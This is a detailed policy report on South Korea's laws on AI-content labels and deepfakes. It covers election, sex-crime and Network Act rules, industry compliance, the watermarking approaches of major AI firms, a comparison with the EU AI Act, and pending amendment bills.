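The Public Official Election Act has two rules on deepfakes, both in force since January 2024. One bans making, editing, sharing or posting deepfakes for campaigning from 90 days before an election until election day. The ban applies to ordinary voters as well as candidates, and the penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won.

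Before the 90 days begin, people may use deepfakes in a campaign if they disclose that AI made them. Anyone who doesn't can face an administrative fine of up to 10 million won, and criminal penalties if the video also spreads false claims about a candidate. Of these laws, this one comes closest to a general labeling duty for people who post, but it covers only campaign material.

For the local elections on June 3, 2026, the full ban began on March 5. A volunteer who posted a lifelike AI video of a mayoral candidate on March 1 had to label it. Posting the same video for the campaign on March 10 was illegal even with a label. The maker of the volunteer's video tool had to label the file on both dates, because the election law does not replace the maker's duty under Article 31.

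The election law describes deepfakes in nearly the same words as Article 31(3), so it also leaves unclear whether obvious fantasy is covered, such as a photorealistic video of a candidate riding a dragon. The uncertainty matters more under the election law because a person who guesses wrong can go to prison, while a company that mislabels a deepfake under the AI Basic Act first gets an order to correct it.

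### Sexual deepfakes

A label does not make a sexual deepfake legal. South Korea's special act on sexual crimes bans making or spreading sexual material that manipulates a person's face, body or voice against their will. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won, and spreading such material online for profit carries at least three years in prison. Since the act was amended in 2024, prosecutors no longer have to show that the maker meant to distribute the material.

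The law also punishes people who possess, buy, store or view the images. They face a maximum of three years in prison or a 30 million won fine, according to Asia Business Daily's *Possession or Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Material Punishable by Imprisonment*. The National Assembly passed this change on September 26, 2024, by 241 votes to none, with eight abstentions, soon after the Telegram cases became a national scandal.

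A student who makes a sexual image of a classmate commits a crime whether or not the picture has an "AI" logo, and a friend who keeps it may also be committing one. A watermark could help investigators identify the tool, but the offense depends on the content and the lack of consent.

### False or manipulated information

The third law, the Network Act, covers much more than AI. The National Assembly amended it in December 2025 to address illegal information and false or manipulated information, and the changes took effect on July 7, 2026. The amendment passed 170 to 3 with four abstentions, and many opposition lawmakers boycotted the vote, according to DW's *South Korea's 'fake news' law tests press autonomy* (2026).

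The law mainly targets people who publish for a living. Kim (2026), in *South Korean law targeting 'fake news' takes effect*, an Associated Press report, describes damages of up to five times the proven loss against news organizations and large social media channels that spread such information to cause harm or make a profit. Shin & Kim give the thresholds in the accompanying decree:

- The higher damages apply to someone who has posted at least three items in the previous three months and earns advertising or similar income from them. The person must also have at least 100,000 subscribers or average at least 100,000 views a month.
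- The media commission can fine someone up to 1 billion won (about $656,000) for spreading information at least twice after a final court judgment has found it illegal, false or manipulated. The same test of three items and income applies, but not the audience threshold.
- Social networks, online communities and video-sharing services have extra duties if they averaged at least one million daily users over the last three months of the previous year. They must set a policy on such information, handle reports about it and publish reports on their work.

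Suppose a YouTuber with 120,000 subscribers and advertising income posts an AI-made video of rats in a real restaurant's kitchen, knowing it is fake. If the owner proves a loss of 20 million won, a court can award up to 100 million won. Someone with 300 followers who posts the same video would not face the higher damages, though the owner could still sue for the loss.

The law is also not meant to cover ordinary opinions or private chats on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app, according to *내 SNS 글도 처벌?* ("Can I be punished for my social media posts?") (유, 2026). A streaming service that shows only films it has licensed seems to fall outside the platform duties because its users post nothing.

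Whether content is false is a separate question from whether AI made it, so a lie typed by hand can be harmful false information while an unlabeled AI video of a cat is not. A clear AI label may help a poster show that they did not intend to deceive anyone, but it would not excuse a defamatory claim in the narration.

#### The first decisions

The first decisions came from the industry. The Korea Internet Self-Governance Organization (KISO), whose members include Naver and Kakao, reviews posts that its members find hard to judge. On September 22, 2026, its special committee found that 3 of 11 posts were false or manipulated information, and KISO asked members to delete them and block access. 변 (2026), in *KISO 허위조작정보 조치 사례 나왔다* ("KISO's first measures on false information"), describes the three:

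- an advertisement for earthen beds claiming that South Korea had the world's highest rate of tuberculosis because of heated concrete floors;
- a post in which a business presented another company's work photos as its own;
- a post that used an AI-made newspaper page to distort the history of the May 18 democracy movement of 1980.

KISO's guidelines require that the poster know the information is false or manipulated and intend to cause harm or gain an unfair benefit. They also require that the post harm someone's rights or the public interest. Two of the three posts were commercial, and only the third reportedly involved AI. The requests came from a private body to its own members, so they do not show how a court would award damages.

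YouTube makes such decisions under its own policies, and critics told 변 that this puts Korean platforms at a disadvantage. The National Assembly's research service doubted that a private body could keep judging posts one by one and proposed a separate law. Others feared that another law would add to the confusion.

#### Journalists' objections

Journalists' groups consider the law too vague and fear that it will discourage reporting on powerful people. The Journalists Association of Korea told the Associated Press that the mere prospect of repeated damage claims could have an "unavoidable chilling effect". The Seoul Foreign Correspondents' Club also worried about the law's effect on the media's work. According to DW, the US government and a United Nations agency criticized the law too.

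The law has some protection against abuse. It exempts public-interest reporting from damages claims, according to the media commission. A court can also dismiss a suit meant to obstruct legitimate criticism. If the plaintiff is a public figure, such as a candidate or the head of a large business group, the court must order publication of the dismissal, Shin & Kim write. This should deter some weak claims, but a small newsroom still has to pay a lawyer until the court dismisses the suit.

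The commission also answered the charge of censorship by pointing out that private platforms, rather than the government, decide on reported posts, but this answers only part of the objection. Kim Hong-yeol, a professor at Duksung Women's University, warned that platforms might remove lawful posts to avoid liability. The trade group CCIA had opposed the same arrangement in *Proposed Amendments to Korea's Network Act to Control Content* (2025) because the law would make platforms police a vaguely defined category. Seo Hyo-bin, a reporter at the news site iNews24, considered the law's weakest point to be that a platform must act on a report soon, while a court's final judgment may take years.

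This risk would be smaller under a simple duty to preserve labels, because a platform can check an uploaded file for AI metadata without deciding whether an allegation in it, such as that a politician took a bribe, is true.

The People Power Party announced on the day the law took effect that it would file a constitutional complaint and try to amend the law again, the Electronic Times reported. More than 100 days later, confusion remained over whom the higher damages covered, according to 박 (2026) in *중복 규제에 후속 입법 필요* ("Overlapping rules need follow-up legislation").

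### The bill on AI-made advertisements

The plan to require people who post AI-made advertisements to label them does not appear to have become law by mid-November 2026. It is easy to confuse with the Network Act amendments that took effect in July because it would amend the same act.

The idea goes back at least to 2024, when the media commission's predecessor wanted large platforms to have users confirm whether their photos and videos were AI-made. Asia Business Daily's *Nakao AI Content to Get 'Tags'* named Naver blogs and KakaoTalk chats among the places where users would do this. Companies asked for more time to prepare.

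On December 10, 2025, Prime Minister Kim Min-seok announced a new version of the plan after a wave of ads with fake AI doctors and experts. The Asia Business Daily reported that it would impose three duties. People who post AI-made photos or videos would have to label them, probably by ticking a box during the upload. Platforms would have to tell them about this duty and how to comply, and users would not be allowed to remove or damage the label.

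The government left the National Assembly to decide whether the duty would cover only advertisements or all AI content. Jeon Yong-gi of the ruling Democratic Party and Kim Sang-hoon and Park Jung-hoon of the People Power Party had sponsored legislation there. Either rule would cover the supplement seller, but only the wider one would cover a teenager who posts an AI picture of a friend.

*South Korea to require advertisers to label AI-generated ads* (Associated Press, 2025) reported that the labeling duty would begin in 2026. The government aimed to start it that year, and the media commission hoped to amend the law in the first half. In February 2026, Shin & Kim reported only that lawmakers had introduced a bill that would impose a labeling duty on ad publishers.

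Lawmakers kept proposing similar rules after that. In March, Break News reported that Park Sung-hoon of the People Power Party had announced a Network Act bill with fines for failing to label AI output. It also reported his plan to make foreign companies' domestic agents handle complaints. Another bill, on preserving AI labels, reached the Assembly on June 18. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Network Act including provisions on preservation of AI-generated labels* (2026) lists it as under deliberation.

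Park Ji-yeon's November call for a separate law suggests that the Assembly had passed no clear platform duty by then. Less direct evidence suggests the same about posters. In September, 박 (2026) reported in *지하철서 SNS 보기 겁나요* ("I'm afraid to open social media on the subway") that the state body that reviews online content had no separate standard for AI when it judged sexual ads. Its strongest online sanction was to block access. The proposed duty therefore has no start date, and advertisers have to consult other laws.

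Kim Myung-joo, the head of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, told Park that the government should use existing advertising law and pressure platforms through guidelines. Kim did not expect separate rules for AI ads. Advertising law already binds the business that profits from an ad, but it does not cover fake news clips that sell no product.

### A fake doctor selling a supplement

Suppose a Korean company uses another firm's AI tool to make a lifelike video of an invented doctor. The doctor recommends the company's joint supplement and claims it cured his knee pain. The company posts the ad on a large social network without any label, and a popular YouTuber reposts it for a fee.

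| Who | Law | What they may have to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| The AI tool's operator | AI Basic Act | A missing label, but only if the clip had none when it left the tool |
| The supplement company | Fair Labeling and Advertising Act | Failing to disclose the virtual person, and making false claims |
| The supplement company | Food labeling act | False food advertising, plus the use of an AI-made expert once the new ban applies |
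| The YouTuber | Network Act | Knowingly spreading false information for profit |
| The social network | Network Act | Failing to handle reports about the video, if it meets the user threshold |
| Someone who only cropped out the tool's logo | None of these laws for the cropping itself | Nothing, unless they are also responsible for the ad |

The supplement company bears the most responsibility. The Fair Trade Commission's rule on AI-made people in ads took effect on June 1, 2026, so the company should have shown the words "virtual person" beside the doctor. In a blog post, the disclosure would go in the title or at the start of the text, according to Chambers' *KFTC amends regulations and guidelines on AI related advertising* (2026).

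The label would not make this ad lawful. The doctor is not a real person, so his story of a cure does not reflect any real experience, and the guidelines treat such a testimonial as potentially unlawful advertising if it is false, exaggerated or deceptive. The Asia Business Daily reported in December 2025 that, under the advertising act, the Fair Trade Commission could fine a company up to 2% of the sales connected with an illegal ad. If the ad brought in 500 million won, the fine would be at most 10 million won. The government planned a significant increase, and Chambers reports that higher fines for repeat violators took effect in July 2026.

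Food law is stricter about fake experts. Article 8 of the food labeling act, which the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety (2024) administers, already bans false advertising. Economist Korea's *AI Doctor Ads Banned* reports that the National Assembly has since passed amendments banning food and medicine ads that feature AI-made experts. According to the article, the ban will take effect after a grace period, but no date is given, so it is safer to rely on Article 8 for an ad posted today. Once the new ban applies, writing "virtual person" beside the doctor would not make the company's ad legal.

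The ministry also has staff to look for such ads. In March 2026 it set up an emergency team on improper food practices, with 9 permanent members and 31 others on call. Shin & Kim mention fake AI experts among the reasons for the team. It can seek administrative penalties or refer a company for prosecution.

The tool's operator is in a much better position. It has followed the guidelines if it put a logo on the clip for its full length, even if the supplement company then cropped the logo out. If the clip never had a label, the science ministry could take up the case, but during the grace period it would do so only if the harm were serious. An ad that persuaded patients to stop taking essential medicine and led to a death might be serious enough.

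The YouTuber's liability depends on the size of the channel and on what they knew. A large channel that knew the doctor and the cure were made up could owe up to five times the proven loss. KISO's decision on the earthen beds shows that the industry already treats some false health advertising as false information. But a customer who spent 60,000 won on the supplement could recover at most 300,000 won for that loss, which is hardly worth a lawsuit.

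The AI Basic Act does not require the social network to label the video. If the network is large enough, it must handle a report about the video, and it could remove the ad without waiting for a customer to sue. Because the doctor is invented, no one can complain that the video stole their face. If the company had copied a real doctor, that person could report the video and might sue for defamation or the use of their likeness.

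## The first year of compliance and the evidence on labels

From January to autumn 2026, companies had to apply the new rules while the science ministry held off on most investigations and fines. The main figures from this period are tallies of companies' questions and plans, so they provide little evidence of how many services label their output correctly.

### Questions to the ministry

By late September, the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries about the act, 조 reported. The largest group, 212 queries (46%), was about transparency. Another 117 were about whether an AI system counts as high-impact.

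These numbers show where companies wanted help, but they don't measure compliance. One company may have asked five questions, and a company unaware of Article 31 would have asked none. Transparency would probably lead the list even if its rules were clear, because far more companies run a chatbot or an image tool than an AI system for diagnosing cancer.

Some complaints were about points the rules already seem to cover. In October, the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents big business, objected that AI used only inside a company faces the same regulation as AI services for customers, according to the Busan Ilbo. The decree exempts an operator's internal use from the notice and label requirements. The federation may have been objecting to the act's other duties, or its members may not trust the exemption.

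### How ready the startups were

The most widely quoted figure on readiness comes from a Startup Alliance survey of 101 AI startups, published on December 3, 2025. Only 2% had a plan and were preparing, according to The Asia Business Daily's *98% of AI Startups "Unprepared for AI Basic Act"*. Another 48.5% did not know the details of the act and were unprepared, and 48.5% knew about it but had not done enough to prepare.

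The survey covered the whole act. When asked which provision would restrict them most, 15.8% of the startups chose the labeling of AI output, fewer than chose safety certification (27.7%), transparency about training data (23.8%) or the rules on high-risk AI (17.8%). Many of the startups outside the 2% may have had no plan for the act as a whole, so the figure doesn't show that they were unable to label a picture.

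They also could not have planned in much detail, because the government had not yet finished the decree or the guidelines. The burden they mentioned most often was "unclear standards," and one of the points they found vague was the scope of the notice duty. Startup Alliance also had a position to defend, since its report asked the government to vary the labeling duty by type of media and level of risk.

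The Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of the World's First AI Framework Act* reported that speakers discussed the figure on January 6, 2026, at a National Assembly roundtable that Startup Alliance held with the lawmaker Hwang Jeonga. The Electronic Times cited it again on December 8, 2026, in an article on employers' calls for a longer grace period. By then the figure was a year old, so it can't show how many startups had prepared in the meantime.

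According to The Asia Business Daily's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?*, one startup's policy manager had 420 pages of lower-level rules and guidelines to review and could do almost no other work. He thought his company was relatively lucky because it had someone to do the reading. Startups without legal staff were rushing to find law firms.

Companies also worried about doing the work twice. An AI developer quoted by the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, said that a company might build its system around the provisional criteria and then have to rebuild it when the rules changed. The work needed to change a label depends heavily on the labeling method. A company can rewrite an on-screen notice in an afternoon, but replacing a watermark may mean changing the software that produces every file.

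### Is an invisible label worth using?

Critics say that the message a company must add to a hidden label makes such labels practically useless, 조 reported.

That goes too far for a typical image app. Suppose a restaurant owner downloads a cartoon of a dancing prawn for a menu. If the app uses an invisible label, it shows the owner a one-sentence message in the download window. Diners never see the message, and the picture has no visible mark, so the invisible label keeps its main advantage. A visible label would put a logo on every copy of the menu.

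The complaint is more convincing for services that have no such window. A program might request pictures from an image generator overnight and place them straight into a catalog, with nobody at a screen to read a message. The company would have to put the message somewhere else, perhaps in an email or a report, and a small logo could well be easier.

A legal expert quoted by 조 proposed instead making AI model developers responsible for labels, because they have the technical means to add invisible watermarks. This would help small companies that build apps on someone else's model. They can write a line of metadata, but few could design a watermark that survives editing. However, the developer usually has no contact with the app's customers and can't show them a message, so the app company would still have to do that unless the government also dropped the message requirement. A bill in the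 National Assembly would divide the work between model developers and app companies.

### The game studios' question

At the law firm Hwawoo's forum on August 18, 2026, Jung Ho-sun addressed whether game screenshots and recordings need a label, and said that a general notice in the game and internal records of AI use should be enough. This is a law firm's opinion and does not bind the ministry or a court.

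Kim Jong-il, who heads Hwawoo's game center, called the act milder than the regulation the game industry is used to. 문 reported that Kim sees the disclosure rules for loot boxes, which are paid items with random contents, as a way to police companies, and the AI Basic Act as an administrative rule meant to secure safety and the user's right to know. Like Jung, he advised studios to separate the AI tools that staff use from the AI features that players encounter.

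A studio has to recheck whether it is an operator as its tools change. If an update lets a writer's quest-drafting tool write quests for players as they play, the studio becomes an operator. The internal records that Jung recommended would help the studio notice this change, although players would learn nothing from them.

Foreign studios face a further difficulty because the Korean authorities may ask their domestic agent for documents. Lee Seung-hun, who chairs the country's game rating committee, told the forum that an agent that exists only on paper would not work under the act. The agent would need to understand how the company's AI is built and answer the government directly.

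### What Naver, Kakao and smaller services did

Some companies began by revising their terms of use. Kakao's revised terms took effect on February 4, 2026, and the company attributed the change to its upcoming AI services and the AI Basic Act, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Revises Terms Ahead of AI Service Launch*. Users noticed a clause allowing Kakao to analyze their usage records and patterns. Kakao denied that it was collecting more personal data.

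Flamel, a smaller online service, announced changes to its terms of service on February 13. Its *Notice of Terms of Service Update* (2026) cites the new rules on advance notice and on labels for AI content, including deepfakes, as a reason. The new terms took effect on March 16, almost eight weeks after the act did. Flamel may have had notices on its screens before then, so the date alone doesn't prove a breach. The notice also mentions clarifying users' obligations, which a company can impose by contract even though Article 31 does not bind users.

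Naver and Kakao went further than the act in their shopping services, where sellers post the AI pictures. The act normally treats these sellers as users. Since July 10, 2026, Naver has required sellers to disclose images and videos that they made or altered with AI, the Electronic Times reported in August.

At first, Naver also restricted AI content for goods that can directly affect health, including medical devices, health supplements, baby food and fresh food. It soon relaxed this rule and now allows AI content in those categories if the seller discloses it. A Naver representative said that restricting even simple background and color corrections, or added speech bubbles, could discourage sellers from making content and marketing their goods.

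Kakao requires labels on AI-made product pages and images too, but it exempts two kinds of picture:

- simple corrections, such as removing a background or adjusting brightness and color;
- staged images that use the actual product on sale.

Under the second exemption, a seller who uses AI to place a real mug on an invented kitchen table doesn't have to label the picture on Kakao, even though the act may require the AI tool's operator to mark it visibly. The rules differ because the act's test is whether the picture looks real, while Kakao's is whether it misrepresents the product, which is what a shopper most needs to know.

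Both companies ban AI content that deceives shoppers or distorts product information. They can demand corrections from repeat violators or block their sales. A sales ban could hurt a small shop immediately, even though the ministry can't fine the shop under the act.

### Google and OpenAI

The large American companies changed their labels in the summer of 2026, mainly because of the EU's new rule on machine-readable marks. ZDNet Korea's *[SW키트] 美 빅테크, 'AI 워터마크' 정책 구체화…주요 내용은* (2026) ("US Big Tech spells out its AI watermark policies") describes a shift from visible marks to hidden ones. South Korea asks for the opposite for lifelike output.

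On August 14, Google announced that users could turn off the visible watermark on images, videos and music. Its invisible watermark, SynthID, stays in the file along with C2PA metadata. Google said the option is not available where the law requires a visible mark (quoted in Thurrott's *Google Gemini users can now hide watermarks on their AI generated media*).

South Korea appears to be one of those places. Search Engine Journal reported that, according to the help page for Google's video tool Flow, videos made in India, South Korea and Vietnam carry a visible watermark. Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini just made it easy to remove watermarks from AI images* describes the same restriction. Google had not yet published a list of countries for the Gemini app.

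If Google puts a visible mark on every video from South Korea, it does more than the act requires. It could lawfully give a Korean cartoonist an animated clip with only a hidden label and a message. But it would then have to sort cartoons from lifelike clips, and it would break the rule if it mistook a lifelike clip for a cartoon. Marking every video is simpler and safer, so Korean designers may lose a choice that the decree meant to give them.

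The rule also seems to depend on where someone makes the video. A person in Tokyo could turn off the mark, make a lifelike clip and post it where people in Seoul will see it. It is unclear whether Article 4 applies to a tool used only in Japan if people in South Korea later see the clip.

OpenAI's marks differ by type of file. The table compares those that ZDNet Korea described with the Korean guidelines for lifelike exported output:

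| OpenAI output | Marks reported in August 2026 | What the Korean guidelines ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Images | SynthID and C2PA metadata | A visible mark in the image |
| Audio | An inaudible signal, on supported audio | A spoken notice at the start |
| Sora 2 video | A moving visible watermark and C2PA metadata | A visible mark throughout the AI-generated part |
| Text | No watermark yet | No deepfake rule, since it covers only sound, images and video |

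Only the video marks would clearly meet the guidelines. A photorealistic ChatGPT image with only hidden marks would not meet them unless OpenAI adds a visible mark for people in South Korea. The article covers OpenAI's general policy and doesn't mention a Korean version.

xAI took a different approach for Grok's text. It had announced no invisible watermark for it by mid-August and only recommended that people who distribute Grok's output add a phrase such as "written with Grok". That leaves the work to the user, while Article 31 gives it to the operator. xAI does put visible marks on Grok's images and videos.

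### Do labels survive editing and uploading?

Labels under the Korean guidelines do not have to pass a durability test, so they may be gone by the time later viewers see the content. Metadata that disappears in a screenshot satisfies the guidelines as well as a watermark that would survive one, provided the company also gives the message. A company that wants to comply cheaply has little reason to choose the more durable mark.

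More durable watermarks may be available. In July 2026, Meta added an invisible watermark called Content Seal to images from its Muse Image model. ZDNet Korea reported Meta's claim that the watermark survives cropping, compression, resizing and screenshots. Images commonly undergo these changes when people share them on messaging apps or social networks, so a watermark that survived them would remove much of the practical objection to hidden labels.

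However, the claim comes from the company that makes the watermark, and ZDNet Korea's article gives no success rates. Those rates matter because a mark that survives a light crop may not survive a crop to a tenth of the picture, and a detector that finds nearly every marked image is of little use if it also flags many real photographs. Meta has released a trial version of its detection tool, which should let others check at least part of the claim.

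Text is harder to mark because it has no pixels to adjust. Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models would leave a statistical pattern in their writing, and that it would add the technique to existing models over several months. The model follows a set rule when choosing among expressions that mean roughly the same thing. Readers don't notice the pattern, and the text contains no hidden characters.

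As a simplified example of how detection works, suppose a secret rule favors half of the possible words at each point where the model has a free choice. A human text with 200 such choices will have about 100 favored words, usually give or take 7 or so. If the model picks favored words 65% of the time, its text will have about 130, which would almost never happen by chance.

If someone rewrites half of the text, the untouched half still has about 65 favored words, but the new half has only about 50, for a total of 115. Roughly one human text in 50 would score that high by chance. Short texts have the same problem, because with 20 choices the model would produce about 13 favored words, and so would many people.

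This matches the limits described in ZDNet Korea's article, which cites TechCrunch and other foreign media. The pattern may remain after someone changes a few sentences, but it can disappear if they rewrite the whole text. It also can't distinguish an essay Claude wrote from a person's essay that Claude heavily edited. Anthropic therefore treats a positive result as a sign that Claude may have been involved, not as proof of authorship or cheating.

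Even so, such a pattern would help with text that people copy out of a chatbot, because it stays in the words. Under the decree it would still count as a machine-readable label, so the company would also have to tell the user.

South Korea requires only a visible logo on lifelike pictures. The logo survives compression and screenshots, but it can be cropped out, and viewers may not notice that it is missing. The strongest approach would add a hidden watermark in case the logo is lost.

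### Do viewers notice labels and judge better?

A label that survives helps only if the viewer notices it, understands that AI made the content, and then judges the content more accurately. The help desk figures and the startup survey come from businesses and don't cover viewers. ZDNet Korea's account of the summer announcements also includes no figures on how many people notice a label or change their minds because of it.

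People who have doubts about a picture can upload it to OpenAI's verification tool or ask Gemini whether AI made it. On Facebook, Instagram and Threads, Meta also informs people who wouldn't think to check, by reading C2PA and similar metadata from other companies' files and showing an "AI info" label on the post.

Labels could also do harm by making unlabeled fakes more believable, as ITIF argued in 2025. How serious this is depends largely on how much AI content carries a label. Suppose a feed has 100 lifelike videos, of which AI made 20:

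- If 15 of the 20 have labels, 5 of the remaining 85 videos are fake, or about 6%. Viewers who trust unlabeled videos more than before are usually right to do so.
- If only 2 of the 20 have labels, 18 of the remaining 98 are fake, or about 18%. That is hardly better than the original 20%, so extra trust in unlabeled videos would be a mistake.

Even in the first case, the 5 unlabeled fakes may be the most harmful, because people who want to deceive have the most reason to remove a mark or use a tool that adds none. Google's country-specific settings could make this worse, since clips made abroad may reach viewers in Seoul without a visible mark.

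Labels could also lower trust in accurate content. A fruit seller on Naver who uses AI to alter the background of a genuine photo has to disclose it, and a shopper may conclude that the fruit is AI-generated too. Kakao's exemption for simple corrections avoids this, but shoppers then have to rely on Kakao and the seller to judge what counts as simple.

Researchers could measure both effects by showing one group a feed with labels on some of the AI videos and another group the same feed without labels, then comparing how often each group believes the real videos and the unlabeled fakes. For South Korea, the most useful version would add a third group that sees only a message before the feed begins. The comparison would show how much the guidelines' stricter rule for lifelike clips helps.

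## Proposals to change the rules before fines begin

Lawmakers, lawyers and the science ministry proposed changes to Article 31 during its first year. Most concern which company should label what. The EU assigns these duties differently, and its labeling rules took effect in August 2026.

### What the EU requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It sets separate duties for providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them in their business. 김 reported that the European Commission published guidelines on these duties in July.

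Providers must design chatbots, AI agents and virtual characters so people can tell from the first interaction that they are dealing with AI. They must also put a machine-readable mark in text, images, video and audio that AI has made or altered. The mark must be effective, reliable and compatible with other companies' systems.

Deployers must put a recognizable label on deepfakes, and on AI-written texts about public affairs that nobody has properly reviewed before publication. They must also tell people when they use AI to read emotions or sort people by biometric data.

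Systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026, to add the machine-readable marks, according to ZDNet Korea. The extra four months applied only to those marks, so an older chatbot still had to identify itself as AI from August. A new EU ban on AI systems that generate nonconsensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material was due to start the same day as the marking deadline. South Korea punishes people who make such images, but the AI Basic Act does not ban the tools.

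### How the two laws compare

| | EU, Article 50 | South Korea, Article 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Providers and deployers, with different tasks | AI business operators, with no division of tasks |
| A studio that uses another firm's AI in a film | Must disclose deepfakes when the audience sees them | Normally a user, with no duty |
| A cartoon picture | A machine-readable mark | A visible label, or a machine-readable one plus a message |
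| A lifelike picture | A machine-readable mark from the provider and a visible label from the deployer | A visible label from the operator |
| An AI-written article on public affairs | A machine-readable mark, and a visible label if nobody has properly reviewed the text | The same choice as for a cartoon |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover | 30 million won |

The EU requires more of companies in most of these cases, but not all. If a teenager makes a lifelike picture of a flooded street and posts it for fun, a Korean service should already have put a visible mark in the file when the teenager downloaded it. In the EU, the provider only has to add a hidden mark, and a private person is not a deployer, so the picture may reach other people without a visible mark.

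The exemptions also differ. Article 50 of the EU AI Act waives the machine-readable mark if AI only assists with standard editing or does not substantially change the user's input. South Korea has no such exemption, which is why its companies keep asking about spelling and color correction. Neither law requires a notice that a service uses AI when this is obvious. The EU's test is whether it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, while the published summaries of the Korean decree don't mention such a person. Both laws relax the deepfake rule for art, and the EU's version also mentions satire and fiction.

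The EU guidelines require more disclosure than Korean law for AI agents, which can book a table or buy a ticket on someone's behalf. Under the guidelines, companies must disclose at each main step that an AI is acting and for whom, Kang Ji-won of Bae, Kim & Lee told 김. Korean law requires one advance notice to the user, who presumably already knows about the agent. It is much less clear that the law requires notice to the restaurant taking the booking.

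ZDNet Korea puts the EU fine at 3% of turnover. For a company with a turnover of 10 billion won, the EU fine would be 300 million won, ten times the Korean maximum of 30 million won. The Korean maximum is higher only for companies with a turnover below 1 billion won (about $680,000).

### Dividing the duties among companies

Several businesses can be involved in producing and distributing one AI picture. Jeong Won-jun of Lee & Ko described a chain that runs from the developer of a basic model to a company that resells access to it, then to an app, an advertiser and a content platform. The act groups AI developers and providers together as operators, and Jeong argued that it may leave the extent of each one's responsibility unclear.

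Jeong would split the work three ways, 김 reported:

- Providers would add machine-readable marks and supply detection tools and technical documents.
- Service operators would tell people about the AI when they first see the content.
- Platforms and intermediaries would preserve the marks and the information about a file's origin.

The detection tools would let platforms check hidden watermarks. The duty on service operators leaves unclear who must give the notice when a user publishes the content. For example, a travel agency might use an app to make a lifelike image of a beach and put it on a billboard. The app company is not involved when the public first sees the image, so either the company must put the notice in the file, as it does now, or the agency must give it. The second option would also require a wider definition of an operator, because the agency is only a user under the ministry's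 reading.

Jeong also wanted the duties to vary with the risk. Deepfakes, ads that impersonate people, and content about elections, disasters and health would face strict rules, while spelling correction, ordinary editing and internal business use would face lighter ones. This would focus effort on the uses where deception does the most damage. It would also require a company to know the subject of each output, which is easy for an app that makes health ads but hard for a general image generator.

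Companies also want to know in advance what counts as compliance. In the EU, a company that joins the official code of practice can cite the code's measures as evidence that it complies, while one that stays out has to show that its own methods are equally adequate. Jeong proposed something similar for South Korea: a company that followed a recognized standard would be presumed compliant or have a safe harbor. Kang asked for detailed examples of what is and is not a deepfake. These would help with the photorealistic dragon, since a general watermark standard would not settle whether it is a deepfake.

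Small companies would also need practical help, such as shared labeling tools, testing facilities and standard contracts. Contracts could matter as much as watermarks, because an app company that buys access to a model is unlikely to get a detector from the developer unless the agreement requires it.

### What the EU rules mean for Korean companies

Choi Kyoung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University who heads the Korean association for AI law, did not expect the EU rules to have much immediate effect. Choi told ZDNet Korea that Korean companies had long been thinking about the same issues. But Choi thought the government might consult the EU's detailed criteria when amending the Korean provisions on deepfakes and high-impact AI.

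Park Jung-ho, an executive at the Korean company Newen AI, said that compliance would inevitably become more burdensome for companies preparing to expand abroad, although the rules might also make Korean AI more trusted. Jeong warned that if Korean standards drift too far from international ones, a rule that looks light now will later force companies to develop and comply twice.

These views are compatible because they concern different companies. A company whose app serves only people in South Korea can ignore Article 50, but one that also has customers in Berlin cannot rely on a small logo alone. It would save work by putting both kinds of label in every file from the start. It should also check that the hidden mark survives format conversion, further editing and uploading to social networks, as experts advised in 김's article.

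### The bills of July 2026

Lawmakers introduced nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act between June 22 and August 3, 2026, according to 안. Two would change the labeling duty, while most concern other subjects, such as security, training data and AI used to manage workers.

Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party and 16 other lawmakers introduced the first proposal on July 8. It would remove the duty to label when AI only helps with simple editing, such as color correction or generating a background. Its sponsors want to reduce the burden on companies and promote the industry.

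Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party introduced the second on July 26. Under the bill, AI developers would add machine-readable labels to output, and companies that build services on their AI would add labels that users can recognize.

Suppose a baker photographs a cake on a kitchen counter and opens the picture in an editing app that runs on another company's image model. The app brightens the colors and replaces the counter with a garden. The baker downloads the picture for the shop's website.

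| What the AI did | Rule now | Kim's bill | Ahn's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the colors | Unclear, perhaps an ordinary label | No label | A hidden label from the developer and a visible one from the app company, if the photo counts as AI output |
| Also replaced the background | Probably a visible mark, because the garden looks real | No label | Both labels |
| Generated the whole picture, cake included | A visible mark | Same as now | Both labels |

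The baker has no duty in any of these cases, because neither bill, as 안 describes it, would make users label anything.

Kim's bill works well for the first photo, where a label would not help customers. The garden is harmless too, but the exemption would need a limit for misleading backgrounds, such as a river view added to an apartment listing. The EU's exemption probably would not cover that listing, since a new view is a substantial change to the photo. It is unclear from 안's summary whether the bill's exemption would apply to the deepfake rule in Article 31(3) or only to ordinary labels.

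Ahn's bill would end the choice between a visible label and a hidden one. Small app companies would get a ready-made watermark. Developers that only supply models to other businesses would lose the protection they have under the ministry's guidelines.

The bill resembles the EU's approach but could be stricter for harmless content. In the EU, a cartoon needs only a hidden mark, while Ahn's description of the bill mentions no exception that would let the app company omit a visible label. The description also doesn't cover what happens if the app damages the developer's watermark while resizing the picture. Jeong's proposal to preserve existing marks applies to platforms and intermediaries, so it might not cover an app company either.

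The two bills are compatible, since one covers whether a picture needs a label and the other covers who adds it. If both passed, the baker's edited photo would presumably need no label, while a picture of an invented cake would need two labels.

Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. On August 7, two of the nine bills were open for public comment and the other seven were before the Assembly's science committee. On September 28, 조 described a bill that was still under committee review. It seems to be Ahn's, because it divides the duty in the same way.

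### The national plan and Park's proposals

The National AI Strategy Committee, the presidential council on AI, finalized its National AI Action Plan in February 2026, weeks after the act took effect. According to Park, item 34 of the plan directs the science ministry to improve the act's transparency provisions, including by addressing how closely an operator must be connected to an output.

That instruction addresses the central problem with long chains of contracts. Whether a developer whose model is three contracts away from a finished advertisement must label it depends on how the ministry defines the connection.

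Park wants to amend Article 31 to correct the three mistakes he sees in it. The most important change would be to protect the people whom synthetic content might deceive, because a company could then no longer argue that telling the person who ordered the video was enough.

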